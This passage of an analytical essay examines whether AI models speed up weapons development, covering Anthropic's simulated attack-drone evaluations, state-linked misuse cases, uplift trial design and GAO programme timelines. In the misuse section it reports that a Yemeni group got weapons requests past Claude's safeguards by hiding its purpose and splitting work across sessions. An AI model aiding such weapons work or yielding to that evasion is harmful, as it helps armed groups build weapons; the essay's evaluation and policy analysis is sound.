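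Two other sources could easily give a similar impression. *AI on its way to replacing humans in hypersonic weapon design*, an earlier South China Morning Post article by Chen, described a system that learned to analyse wind-tunnel experiments. That would help designers but hardly replace them. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese military requests for AI products often allowed only three to six months. These were mostly small contracts that suggested experimentation and prototyping, and they are not evidence that AI has shortened the development of a major weapon.

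This evidence does not rule out a large secret acceleration. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they warned against taking comfort from this because other countries would try to hide such a breakthrough.

### Google DeepMind's steady progress

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them. This was the case even though AI writes most of the company's production code and the company has the advantages that make AI research easier to speed up than missile engineering.

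Writing code is evidently only part of what determines how fast research goes. Researchers also have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of computers and interpret the results. A missile laboratory has all of these delays and several physical ones. If AI can write most of the code at a software company without visibly changing its rate of progress, then a tenfold saving on test documents is little help in predicting when a missile will be ready.

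The comparison is limited because progress in AI may have been getting harder, in which case a steady trend could hide real help from AI. Anthropic's July revision addressed this possibility. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, also gave a different impression a few weeks later, when he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The report and the interview may reflect different measures, or the effect may have started to show by the time of the interview.

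Google DeepMind could at least check whether successive finished models were improving faster than before. The defence figures compare one test vehicle with an estimate, or the time spent on one document with the time it used to take. A comparable measure for a weapons laboratory would be the time between successive missiles, but a programme that adopted these tools when the Genesis Mission began in November 2025 has had barely a year to produce a missile.

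## Measuring what models can do in weapons engineering

It will take years to see whether AI helps a laboratory develop missiles sooner. In the meantime, a tester can give a model a small weapons-engineering task, allow it a fixed number of attempts and score the result. Anthropic did this in September 2026 with software for attack drones, and on the same day it described people who had tried to use its Claude models for weapons work. The scores and cases show that current models can do some of a weapons engineer's job, but Anthropic did not measure how much time the models would save an expert team.

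### Twelve launches per trial

In the main test, a model had to write software that would fly a simulated drone into a vehicle on a road. It received a written brief and a small quadcopter with a camera and noisy sensors, in a simulation that included wind. It worked alone, without internet access. After each launch it got the kind of record an engineer would collect from a test flight, then revised its code and tried again.

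Each model had five trials at each of nine difficulty levels, and each trial allowed 12 launches, for a total of 540 launches per model. The starting conditions varied from launch to launch so that a model couldn't memorise one scenario, but all the models faced the same set of conditions.

Anthropic compared four of its models with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The table gives the share of launches that hit the vehicle.

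| Setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car in a conspicuous colour | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Conspicuous car at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Car in a drab colour | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camouflaged car, evading car or decoys | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| All nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

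The overall averages depend heavily on how many easy settings Anthropic chose to include. Each setting had 60 launches, so Kimi K3's 15 per cent against the parked car was nine hits, nearly all the hits it made in the test. Opus 5's 20 per cent is also not an estimate of how often a real drone would hit a real car.

The score also combines how quickly a model gets its code working with how often the finished software hits, which a weapons programme would want to know separately. Every launch counts, including early ones when the code may not work yet. A model that missed six times, fixed the problem and then hit six times would score 50 per cent. A model whose finished software hit only half the time would get the same score, though an army would much prefer the first model's software.

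Anthropic attributes Opus 5's lead partly to how it worked. Opus 5 changed about 9 per cent of its code between launches, compared with 25 per cent for Mythos Preview, and it was the only model to build a small simulation of the drone to test its code before using up a launch. Testing in simulation first would be more useful in a missile programme, where a failed flight can delay work by months.

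One further test involved dropping a payload on a target, and another involved navigating when the satellite positioning signal was missing or false. With a stationary target, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 landed essentially every payload within five metres, and Kimi K3 did so on 83 per cent of flights. When the target weaved in gusty wind, Opus 5 did so on 28 per cent of flights and no other model exceeded 7 per cent. In the navigation test, every model except Sonnet 5 could reach its destination with a good signal. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 arrived within five metres on about a third of its flights, while Kimi K3 ended up more than 100 metres away. No model solved the hardest setting.

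The gap between an open model and the leading models therefore depends heavily on the task. A government limited to Kimi K3 would have lost little of the leading models' capability on the easiest payload task, but nearly all of it on the harder navigation tasks. None of these scores can trigger Anthropic's weapons-development threshold, because the company still tests for it only through AI research.

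### Six cases of misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of its cases concerned conventional weapons, and most of the users appeared to be connected to a government or its arms industry.

| Country | What the users worked on | State connection, as Anthropic assessed it |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen | Software for a guided rocket and two longer-range missile projects | None stated |
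| China | A specification and proposal for a system to stop torpedoes | Associated with a defence manufacturer hoping to supply the navy |
| China | Software for planning attacks on air defences | A researcher linked to institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences |
| China | Intelligence on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings intended for senior party, military or security officials |
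| Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Freelancers who claimed state funding, which Anthropic could not verify |
| Russia | Buying goods with both civilian and military uses | A self-described manager at a Moscow design bureau, probably buying for government and defence customers |

One of the Yemeni group's projects was a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and another included a hypersonic glide vehicle, the same class of weapon as Dark Eagle. But the only weapon the group is known to have launched was a guided rocket. That test apparently failed, and the users returned to Claude within hours to ask why.

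Anthropic did not name the group. The Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, control northern Yemen. In the Associated Press story *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*, El Deeb (2026) quoted a Houthi official who called it "unreasonable and illogical" to think the movement would rely on open sources for its weapons.

The torpedo case is closer to the work of the 500 missile engineers. The user had Claude build parts of the control software and write a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. Claude also played a hostile expert reviewer, and the user revised each draft in response. Anthropic wrote that this shortened development but did not say by how much. It could hardly have known, since it had no record of how long the manufacturer's earlier proposals had taken.

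The users in all six cases had Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not Anthropic's Mythos class. Even so, Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said models had recently become much more useful for this work. In Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), he said that a year earlier they would not have been as good at improving the software on a drone or missile.

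Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to these users and shared information with other companies and public bodies. It also introduced new automated filters, called classifiers, to block requests related to weapons development and high-yield explosives. The company expects the filters to make mistakes because civilian engineers ask many of the same questions. Its earlier safeguards had blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests, but the group got others through by hiding its purpose and splitting the work across sessions.

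A ban also doesn't undo what a user has already built. The Yemeni group had simulation tools that ran without Claude, and the Chinese air-defence researcher had connected the planning software to a separate model on an internal network.

### What a score leaves out

The drone tests were entirely in simulation, and Anthropic concedes that for battlefield engineering "nothing substitutes for testing in hardware". Its earlier drone study, *Project Pilot*, did include a flight with a real drone. The testing company Andon divided the job of finding and following a particular person in an office into five tasks. Andon's staff set a baseline with the help of coding agents, and in simulation Claude Fable 5 beat it on every task except mapping the office. In the real flight, the model followed the person well but couldn't get from room to room, and Anthropic reported that it flew confidently into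 a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

The drone failed because of mapping, the one task on which the model had fallen short in simulation. The simulation had therefore revealed the problem in advance, but only because Andon had included mapping among the tasks.

Studies in biology have tested models' effect on both planning and laboratory work. CSIS cites one in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect from mid-2025 models on completing a multistage task. The second study does not refute the first, because they measured different things, but someone who had seen only the protocols would probably have expected a better laboratory result. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of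 AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly concluded that tests on paper arguably miss important physical bottlenecks, and that studies of how much models help with physical work are likely needed.

The drone scores could also understate how much a model can help. Anthropic calls them a floor because the models worked without internet access, ready-made solutions to adapt or an engineer to read the flight records with them. A state laboratory could provide all three.

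For judging how much a model would help an expert team, though, the more serious gap is that Anthropic published no result for engineers attempting the same drone tasks. If the missile laboratory's specialists could write equally good software in a week, a model would save them at most a week of work, whether it scored 80 or 100 per cent.

The same publication includes one rough speed comparison, from intelligence work. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a collection of simulated social media posts that Anthropic estimated an analyst would need 2.5 hours just to read, nearly 14 times as long. However, the estimate covers only reading time and no analyst did the task, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much faster an intelligence office would finish its reports.

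### Two teams and a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), a small experiment, directly measured how long people took to program a robot with and without Claude. Eight employees with little robotics experience were randomly split into two teams, only one of which could use Claude. Each team spent a day programming a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. On the four programming tasks that both teams completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other took 361.

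This is the right kind of number for measuring the acceleration of military research, but two teams are far too few to establish the size of the speedup. The team without Claude was faster at some tasks, and the organisers gave it a hint after it had been stuck for a long time, which would have narrowed the gap. The participants were also used to working with Claude every day, and several found it strange to be without it. Working without Claude may therefore have slowed them down more than it would slow engineers who had never relied on a model.

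The result also dated quickly. Ten months after the experiment, in a follow-up also called *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working almost alone. It finished the same four tasks in under ten minutes, nearly 19 times faster than the human team that had used Claude, but it still couldn't get the robot to bring back the ball. A four-year study of state-level uplift would describe models that nobody used any more, and its organisers would do better to design a shorter study they could repeat with each generation of models.

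### Questions for a state laboratory

CSIS lists six things that a dangerous-capability evaluation should measure. The list applies to any actor, from a novice to a government, and the table applies it to the missile laboratory.

| What CSIS would measure | What to record at the missile laboratory |
|---|---|
| The harmful outcome and its threshold | How much sooner an improved missile is ready |
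| The actor and what it already has | The engineers' experience, secret data, computers and test ranges |
| The bottleneck that the model removes or weakens | The tasks that are holding up the schedule |
| The change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise | Days to finish each task, and whether the result passes independent tests |
| The human work and physical limits that remain | Time spent on review, parts, repairs and flight tests |
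| Any help for the defence | Whether the same model speeds up work on countermeasures |

The question about bottlenecks is the hardest for an outside evaluator to answer, because it requires knowing the programme's schedule, which governments usually keep secret.

A randomised trial could address the remaining questions. The organisers would recruit experienced aerospace engineers, group them into teams and randomly assign each team to work with or without a model. Every team would get the same realistic project, such as redesigning a component to a new specification, and would finish only when a prototype passed a fixed set of tests. Reviewers who did not know which teams had used the model would then judge the designs. The organisers would record time spent on desk work separately from time spent waiting for parts or test equipment.

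Trials should measure how well engineers understand their designs as well as how fast they work. In *Project Fetch*, people on both teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better in a quiz on the software library they had used. An engineer who understands a design less well may take longer to find the fault when a missile fails two years later, and a trial that ended with the prototype would not measure that delay. The reviewers could test for it by introducing a fault into each finished design and timing the repair.

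Keeping the comparison fair would also take care. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines increasingly include AI, that participants in the control group may use AI tools after hours, and that incentives may dramatically affect performance. A secure facility without internet access would solve most of the first problem and perhaps some of the second. It would also resemble a real weapons laboratory more than an office would.

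### Twenty teams per group

Suppose that 20 teams work with a model and 20 without, and that the median team takes 18 days with it and 30 without. All the numbers in this example are invented. The estimated speed-up is

*R* = 30 / 18 = 1.67.

How much to trust this depends on how widely the teams' times vary. Suppose that about two thirds of the teams without a model finish in between 18 and 49 days, and that the times in the other group are spread out in the same proportion. Some teams without a model would then be as quick as the typical team with one. Engineering times often have a long upper tail, so it makes sense to work with their natural logarithms. On that scale, the assumed spread corresponds to a standard deviation *σ* of 0.5. With *n* teams in each group, the standard error of the logarithm of *R* is approximately

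1.25 × *σ* × √(2/*n*).

For 20 teams this is about 0.2, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for *R* of about 1.1 to 2.5. The model almost certainly helped in this example, but it might have saved anywhere from a tenth to three fifths of the time.

With five teams per group and the same medians, the interval would run from roughly 0.8 to 3.6, so the organisers could not rule out that the model had slowed the engineers down. To estimate the speed-up to within about 10 per cent, they would need around 330 teams per group, which is not feasible.

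Even with only 20 teams of five engineers per group, the study would need 200 specialists, which is large by current standards. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's recent chemical and biological assessment may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The trial would take roughly 5,000 engineer-days, or a little over 20 person-years, which is about 3 per cent of what Sandia may have spent on its 2011 test flight. Finding 200 qualified people who could leave their normal work would probably be harder than paying them.

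*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests giving up on this kind of statistical precision. It argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how a model changes people's work, because regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. That is good advice for a study with five teams, which could still show that engineers used the model mainly to write test cases. I find it less convincing for frontier safety frameworks, because a capability threshold requires a yes-or-no answer. If a developer set its threshold at a doubling of speed, it would have to decide whether a result of 1.67, with an interval that reaches 2.5, had crossed it.

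The organisers would then have to adjust the trial's result for physical work. Suppose the median team in both groups spent eight days waiting for parts and test equipment. Desk work would then have taken 22 days without the model and 10 with it, so the model made it 2.2 times faster. If similar desk work makes up 40 per cent of a four-year missile programme, and nothing else changes, the programme would take about 38 months instead of 48. It would take 43 months if the share is only 20 per cent, and 32 months if it is 60 per cent. Uncertainty about the share could therefore matter about as much as uncertainty in the trial. The organisers would have to get the share from the records of past programmes, because no experiment with a model can settle it.

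### Unclassified stand-ins

Most evaluators will never see a real missile design, so they need stand-in tasks that use similar skills but no secret information. *Project Pilot* is one example, since finding and following a person with a drone has civilian uses such as search and rescue. Other candidates include designing a small research rocket or a satellite part. Universities and companies could participate, and other researchers could check the results.

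Skill at public engineering problems may not carry over to a weapons laboratory's work. For example, a model could make student rocket teams three times faster but contribute very little to developing a heat shield. Public problems often have published solutions, which the model may have learned in training. The laboratory's hard problems have no published solutions, and some depend on materials or test data that no public task can include.

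A stand-in trial can also underestimate what a model could do for a weapons program. A government might train a model on decades of secret test results that could do much better on weapons than a commercial model does on the stand-in. But security rules might keep the best commercial models off the laboratory's computers for a year or more. A stand-in trial would not reveal either effect.

The choice of task also depends on who writes the test. In *Drone Bench*, a separate drone-control benchmark, Holder observes that people who know the latest AI systems rarely also know classical control theory, and that modern autonomy methods have been tested much more than simpler ones. Holder suspects that most drone control will keep using simple techniques, with AI writing more of the software. If so, a test built around what AI researchers find exciting could miss the dull work where AI would save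 a laboratory the most time.

A government could check whether a public task is a good stand-in for secret weapons work by having the same cleared engineers do both the public task and a secret one, with and without a model. Without publishing the secret results, it could then state whether the speed-ups were similar, or whether the models that helped most on the public task also helped most on the secret one. Rivals would still learn something from that statement about how useful the models were to its weapons engineers, so a government might refuse to make it.

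## From faster design to weapons in service

Even if a trial showed that a model made missile engineers ten times faster at design work, their army would not get the missile ten times sooner. People would still have to build and fly prototypes, certify the design, set up a production line and train crews, and a model may do little to speed up some of these steps. The effect of faster design on the time until a weapon enters service depends heavily on the kind of weapon.

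### Twelve years, partly accelerated

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, publishes an unusually full record of how long American weapons take to reach service. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 major programmes. The 43 that had reached initial service took an average of 132 months, or 11 years, from the programme's start. Another 17 that have not yet reached it are expected to take an average of 149 months, a little over 12 years. That second average may be too low because it leaves out six programmes that have yet to set new dates, most of them after long delays.

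GAO's 12 years run from the start of a programme to "initial operational capability", which usually means that some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. They exclude the additional time needed to field the weapon in useful numbers, as well as decades of earlier research, such as Sandia's work on glide vehicles.

The earlier formula for speeding up one task in a project also works for a whole programme. If the programme lasts *T* years and AI makes the work that fills a share *p* of that time go *s* times faster, then

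new time = *T* × ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI makes 30 per cent of the work in a 12-year programme ten times faster, the programme takes 12 × (0.7 + 0.03), or about 8.8 years. If that 30 per cent took no time, the programme would still take 8.4 years. The table gives other combinations.

| Share of the programme that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
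| 10% | 11.4 years | 10.9 years | 10.8 years |
| 30% | 10.2 years | 8.8 years | 8.4 years |
| 60% | 8.4 years | 5.5 years | 4.8 years |

Doubling the speed of 60 per cent of the work saves as much time as making 30 per cent of it instantaneous. The share of the work that is accelerated, *p*, therefore matters more than extreme speed, but no reliable public figure for it exists.

Digital engineering, in which designers, manufacturers and testers work from shared computer models of a weapon, offers a rough clue to how much time AI could save. In May 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, estimated that it saved about 20 per cent of time and money, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That would cut a 12-year programme to 9.6 years. If the saving came from doing some tasks ten times faster, those tasks would have taken up about 22 per cent of the original schedule. But Kendall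 had struggled to get good data and called the estimate a "ballpark number", as quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force Boss Gives Reality Check On “Over-Hyped” Digital Engineering Revolution*. The estimate also predates today's AI models, so it does not set an upper limit on what they could save.

### Where the formula misleads

The formula treats a programme as a single queue of tasks, but many tasks run side by side. The US Air Force is developing a nuclear cruise missile, the Long Range Standoff weapon (LRSO), while the Energy Department separately updates the warhead it will carry. Suppose the missile took nine years and the warhead ten. Halving the missile's development time would not bring the weapon into service any sooner, because the missile would have to wait for the warhead. The share *p* should therefore include only the tasks that are holding up the programme, and those tasks can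 change as soon as AI removes one of the delays.

Engineers also design a weapon more than once, because after a failed test they revise the design, then build and test again. Suppose a programme goes through four rounds, each with six months of desk work and nine months of building and testing, or 60 months in total. Making the desk work ten times faster cuts this to about 38 months, as the formula predicts. But if better simulation also catches a fault that would have caused one of the failures, the programme needs only three rounds and takes about 29 months. Most of the extra saving is building and testing time, which the formula treats as unaffected by AI.

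Governments also change their requirements. In November 2025, after years of design changes, the US Navy cut its Constellation frigate programme from 20 ships to two. Faster design tools might have settled the frigate's design sooner, or they might have led officials to ask for even more changes. The formula also cannot represent a programme that never delivers. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion developing a control system for GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it.

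### The remaining delays

Engineers need prototypes to find out whether a new technology works outside the laboratory. The Pentagon has a rapid route for programmes that should finish within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that took this route between 2018 and 2025 started with several immature technologies. The F-15EX, a new version of an old fighter, started with mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years. Faster research could therefore help with later stages if laboratories used the time saved to prove a technology before a programme depended on it. But governments would probably meet the same delays later if they used faster research to launch programmes based on newer and less certain ideas.

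Live tests depend on much more than the weapon. At the time of GAO's review, LRSO had made nine test flights and had 27 left before operational testing, in which military crews try the weapon under realistic conditions. The programme had lost four months, largely because the older aircraft supporting the flights were in poor condition, a problem that simulating the missile would not have fixed.

Many weapons must then be certified, and AI could make this step take longer. The Air Force's Sentinel programme, which is developing a new intercontinental nuclear missile, has more source code that needs nuclear certification than it projected. A model that lets programmers write more code would make this worse unless it also helped them show the code was safe.

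Production problems can delay a weapon even after it has flown successfully. Dark Eagle's manufacturers had missing, inconsistent and unclear work standards, which slowed missile production and delayed the second battery by at least six months. Kendall estimated in ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall* that the more sophisticated weapons take a couple of years from order to delivery, and cheaper ones perhaps a few months if the suppliers can keep up.

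Budgets and contracts cause delays unrelated to engineering. Air Force leaders stretched LRSO's production by a year because money was short, which raised the total cost by $347 million. The Army ordered the launchers for its third Dark Eagle battery six months late because Congress had passed only stopgap funding. In a separate report in June 2026, GAO complained that officials often judge a programme by how much it has spent rather than what it has delivered. Programme offices are also short of people. Of 48 that GAO asked about good practice, 40 reported workforce problems, and one had lost 38 per cent of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of those who left.

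Finally, people have to learn to use the weapon and want to use it. The Air Force's Grey Wolf helicopter missed its September 2025 date for initial service because too few aircraft were available for pilots switching from the older model. The Army bought almost 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that soldiers found hard to wear and no better than their existing equipment, and all of them are now in storage. Faster design would have helped only if the Army had listened to the soldiers' complaints and let the engineers start again, because otherwise it would have produced the same unwanted headset sooner.

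### Submarines

Software can have little effect on a weapon's delivery schedule, as the US Navy's Virginia-class attack submarines show. The programme reports that software for the current version, Block V, meets all of its requirements. But in mid-2025 the shipyards were finishing about one submarine a year, half the Navy's goal, and the delivery dates of the first ten Block V boats have slipped by almost three years on average. GAO attributes this to late materials and a shortage of experienced workers.

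The Columbia class, which will carry nuclear missiles, has similar problems. The first boat is at least 18 months behind its contract schedule. To catch up, the builders have moved its major components to a shipyard in Groton, Connecticut, with workers to spare, and they hope to deliver it more than a year before the Navy's estimate of March 2029. AI might help them plan the order of the work, which matters because tasks done out of order can take much longer once the hull fills with equipment. But the crowded hull also limits how many welders can work inside it at once, and better planning cannot remove that limit.

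If desk work takes up a tenth of the time on such a programme, making it ten times faster saves about 13 months in 12 years. That is a useful saving, but one late supplier could cancel it out.

Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Before the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be 50 years ahead of where planners had expected it to be when that boat retired. However, a rival would still have to manufacture the new sensors, place them across large areas of ocean and keep them working. Its ability to find submarines would therefore not improve ten times faster, unless the breakthrough was a better way to analyse signals from sensors it already had.

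### What digital design did for the T-7A

The T-7A Red Hawk is a jet for training American fighter pilots. It is not a weapon, but it is a useful test case because the Air Force and Boeing, which builds it, made specific promises about how computers would shorten its schedule. In *Computer screen to first flight in three years*, Jackson (2020) wrote for Boeing that the aircraft had gone from on-screen design to first flight in 36 months, and that digital methods had halved software development time and cut assembly hours by 80 per cent. Boeing told Defense News (2021) that computing the airflow around the aircraft, instead of waiting for wind-tunnel results, had saved seven to nine months.

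Later stages went less well, as GAO and Breaking Defense's *Inside the secret struggles of the Air Force’s T-7 Red Hawk* (2026) describe in detail.

| Milestone | Original plan | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First flight | Three years from initial design | Achieved, with prototypes |
| First purchase of operational aircraft | 2023 | Approved in April 2026, for 14 aircraft |
| Initial service | 2024 | Autumn 2027 |
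| End of developmental testing | Before the decision to start production | Most of it by April 2028, the rest by May 2029 |

The three-year delay in initial service is at least four times as long as the time saved by computing airflow. The 36 months are also less impressive than they sound, because the aircraft that flew in that time were prototypes from the competition for the contract. The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, considers them so different from the aircraft the Air Force ordered that it will not use their test data in its final evaluation, according to its *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*.

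The ejection seat and the flight-control software caused the first delays, and faulty parts and supply problems caused later ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *T-7 Red Hawk Moves into Production with $219M Contract to Boeing*. The original escape system did not meet the Air Force's minimum safety requirements. To be certified, its replacement has to pass five qualification tests in which engineers fire it from a high-speed sled under different conditions. Darlene Costello, a senior acquisition official, had once hoped that digital methods would build certification into new aircraft and leave real-world testing for the things that most needed it, as the ejection seat evidently did, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Costello*. Kendall later took the view that digital engineering works best with familiar technology, and that anything entirely new needs at least as much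 real testing as before.

Boeing and the Air Force also used less digital engineering than their publicity suggested. In May 2026 the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force greenlights T-7A Red Hawk for production following Milestone C* still described the T-7A as the service's first aircraft designed and built by all-digital methods. Yet the programme has no plans for a digital twin (a virtual copy updated with data from the real aircraft) or a digital thread (a link giving everyone involved the same data throughout the aircraft's life). According to an internal Air Force presentation seen by Breaking Defense, Boeing had not obtained essential data from suppliers about parts whose failure could kill someone. As a result, the Air Force expects to fly the first 82 aircraft with a "serious" airworthiness risk, its second-highest grade.

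The Air Force has kept the date from slipping further partly by agreeing to accept an aircraft roughly as capable as the 60-year-old T-38 and to start production while testing continues. Rodney Stevens, who runs the Air Force's training programmes, said that finishing the tests first would have caused even longer delays, according to NTSA, a training and simulation industry association. For now, the aircraft can't fly in the rain because water could leak through its access panels. Years earlier, Kendall had warned that "the cost of speed is quality" and said that hurried programmes sacrifice things such as maintainability and cyber security, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Speed* reported.

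The causes of the T-7A's delays do not quite support the conclusion that AI will disappoint in the same way. GAO attributes the slow testing mainly to additional engineering analysis, too few aircraft ready to fly, and software that took longer than expected. Today's models could plausibly help with the analysis and the software. Breaking Defense also reported that a backlog of analysis, made worse by a lack of staff, had left the test team with too little ready to test. Digital design sped up the beginning of the programme, but a good AI model might have been more useful in the middle. It would have done much less about missing spare parts, and it could not have recovered data that suppliers had never recorded.

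### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

Drones in Ukraine are at the other extreme. Most small drones depend on radio links and many use satellite navigation, so both armies try to jam these signals. When a new jammer appears, engineers change the drone's frequencies, antennas or navigation software, and the other side then adjusts its jammers. Soldiers and manufacturers commonly say these updates take weeks, but this is a rough description because there are no records like GAO's from which to measure an average.

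These updates are fast because most of the stages that delay a new weapon are already complete. The factory is making the drone, the army has paid for it and the pilots know how to fly it. Suppose engineers spend four weeks diagnosing a problem and rewriting software, then two weeks testing the fix and getting it to the front. If AI makes the diagnosis and rewriting ten times faster, the update takes 2.4 weeks instead of six. In this example AI speeds up two thirds of the work, a much larger share than seems likely for a submarine.

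A few weeks can also matter more at the front than a year does in a submarine programme. Suppose each drone update works until enemy engineers adapt their jammers to it, and the drones then fail until the next update. If each side needs six weeks to respond, the drones work half the time. If AI cuts the drone engineers' response to 2.4 weeks while the jammer engineers still need six, the drones work 71 per cent of the time. If AI speeds up both sides equally, the drones again work half the time. Real updates are messier because old drones and jammers stay in use, but the example shows how a lasting difference in speed could have a military effect without a new class of weapon.

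Software cannot solve every problem, even in Ukraine. Since 2024 both armies have used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt. These drones require a large supply of cable and pilots who have learned to fly without snagging it. Armies also need enough drones, because software updates are of little use once the drones run out. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* argues that quantity has become an advantage in itself, in contrast to the 1990s, when armies relied on precision weapons.

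### Whether adoption is decisive

Some scholars and officials think that how well a military adopts a technology matters more than how early it gets it. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that adopting a military innovation takes money and a willingness to reorganise. Aircraft carriers required a lot of both, so few navies mastered them. Jeffrey Ding made a broader argument about economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding thinks the countries that gain most from technologies with many uses, such as electricity, are those that spread them widely with the help of many ordinary engineers, even if another country made the breakthrough.

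The national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed often took a similar view of AI. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, said its military impact would depend mainly on "the assimilation process". He compared an institution that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

Weapons programmes have been slow to adopt even the previous generation of tools. Of the 48 programmes GAO examined, four were developing or planning a full digital twin and seven a digital thread. LRSO's managers said a digital thread was harder to build because they worked on classified computers cut off from other networks. The same isolation would make AI models harder to adopt. Slow adoption can therefore limit how much AI speeds up the laboratory's work, as well as the army's use of the result.

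Besides speeding up design, AI can write software updates for weapons in service, help run factories and analyse tests. Suppose that in the 12-year programme, design takes 30 per cent of the time, testing and certification 30 per cent, production 30 per cent, and budgets and training the remaining 10 per cent. Making design ten times faster cuts the programme to 8.8 years, as calculated earlier. If AI also makes testing 1.5 times faster and production 1.2 times faster, the programme takes about seven years. These modest speedups save another 1.8 years, five times what it would save to make design instantaneous instead of ten times faster.

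There is some evidence for each part of this reply. The Army put two of its new air-defence radars on Guam before they officially entered service, and it uses comments from soldiers there to improve the system while continuously delivering new software. The Air Force's tool for drafting test plans and the T-7A's backlog of analysis both suggest that AI could save time in testing. An air-launched hypersonic missile programme is recording digital manufacturing data for every part with a serial number, a practice that might have prevented the T-7A's trouble with suppliers. The case for automated factories is the weakest. Boeing cut assembly hours for the T-7A by 80 per cent, but the aircraft was still late because the delays had other causes.

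The sceptics are right that faster design will make little difference for submarines. The main constraint is a shortage of materials and skilled workers, which AI will ease only if it changes how shipyards work. Danzig's metaphor of a wired jaw does not fit this case, because the US Navy has operated nuclear submarines for decades and wants more of them.

Danzig's account fits weapons that require a new way of fighting, such as the Army's headset or a large force of drones that takes over work from crewed aircraft. An army can receive such equipment quickly and still get little from it for years, because officers have to work out new tactics and sometimes give up units they value. War can speed this up considerably. The Belfer Center describes how Ukraine directed long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson by using Palantir software to combine commercial satellite images with secret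 intelligence.

Missiles like Dark Eagle fall in between. A model might have helped rewrite the unclear work standards on Dark Eagle's production line, and it could speed up the analysis of a failed flight. The Army would still need to fly the missile again and build it in militarily useful numbers. Cheaper missiles with established production lines should benefit more, particularly when the improvement is in their guidance software.

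The reply is strongest for software on weapons already in service, including drones, jammers and radars. AI could shorten most of the process of getting an idea into combat use, and a country at war would have strong reasons to allow this. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. By January 2026 LRSO's programmers had delivered 12 of its 14 planned software releases and expected to finish in March, but the programme did not expect to resolve the risks of nuclear certification until November.

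## How faster weapons development could weaken deterrence

Governments react to the weapons they expect a rival to have, as well as to those already in service. If a rival's laboratories start working several times faster, a government might build more weapons, put its forces on higher alert or even attack while it still expects to win. No publicly known crisis has begun this way because of AI. The concern rests on theory, some history and a few scenarios, and there are serious objections to each.

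### Why a second strike matters

Deterrence means persuading a possible attacker that an attack would do it more harm than good. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that a state can do this by showing that the attack would probably fail, or that its consequences would be unacceptable even if it succeeded. Nuclear states rely mainly on threatening such consequences, because none has a reliable defence against a large missile attack.

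A state's threat to retaliate against an attack is credible only if some of its nuclear weapons would survive the attack. The weapons that could survive and retaliate are its *second-strike force*. Missile silos have fixed positions that a rival can learn, so the United States, Britain, France and Russia rely heavily on submarines, which are hard to find.

Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea, and a rival has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one in a surprise attack. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one submarine survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. A single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities, so the attack would be reckless. But the outcomes are no longer independent if one advance, such as a new sensor, lets the rival locate the whole fleet at once.

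Treaties used to limit how far the United States and Russia could respond to such fears by building more weapons. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this left strategic nuclear weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972.

### Two clocks

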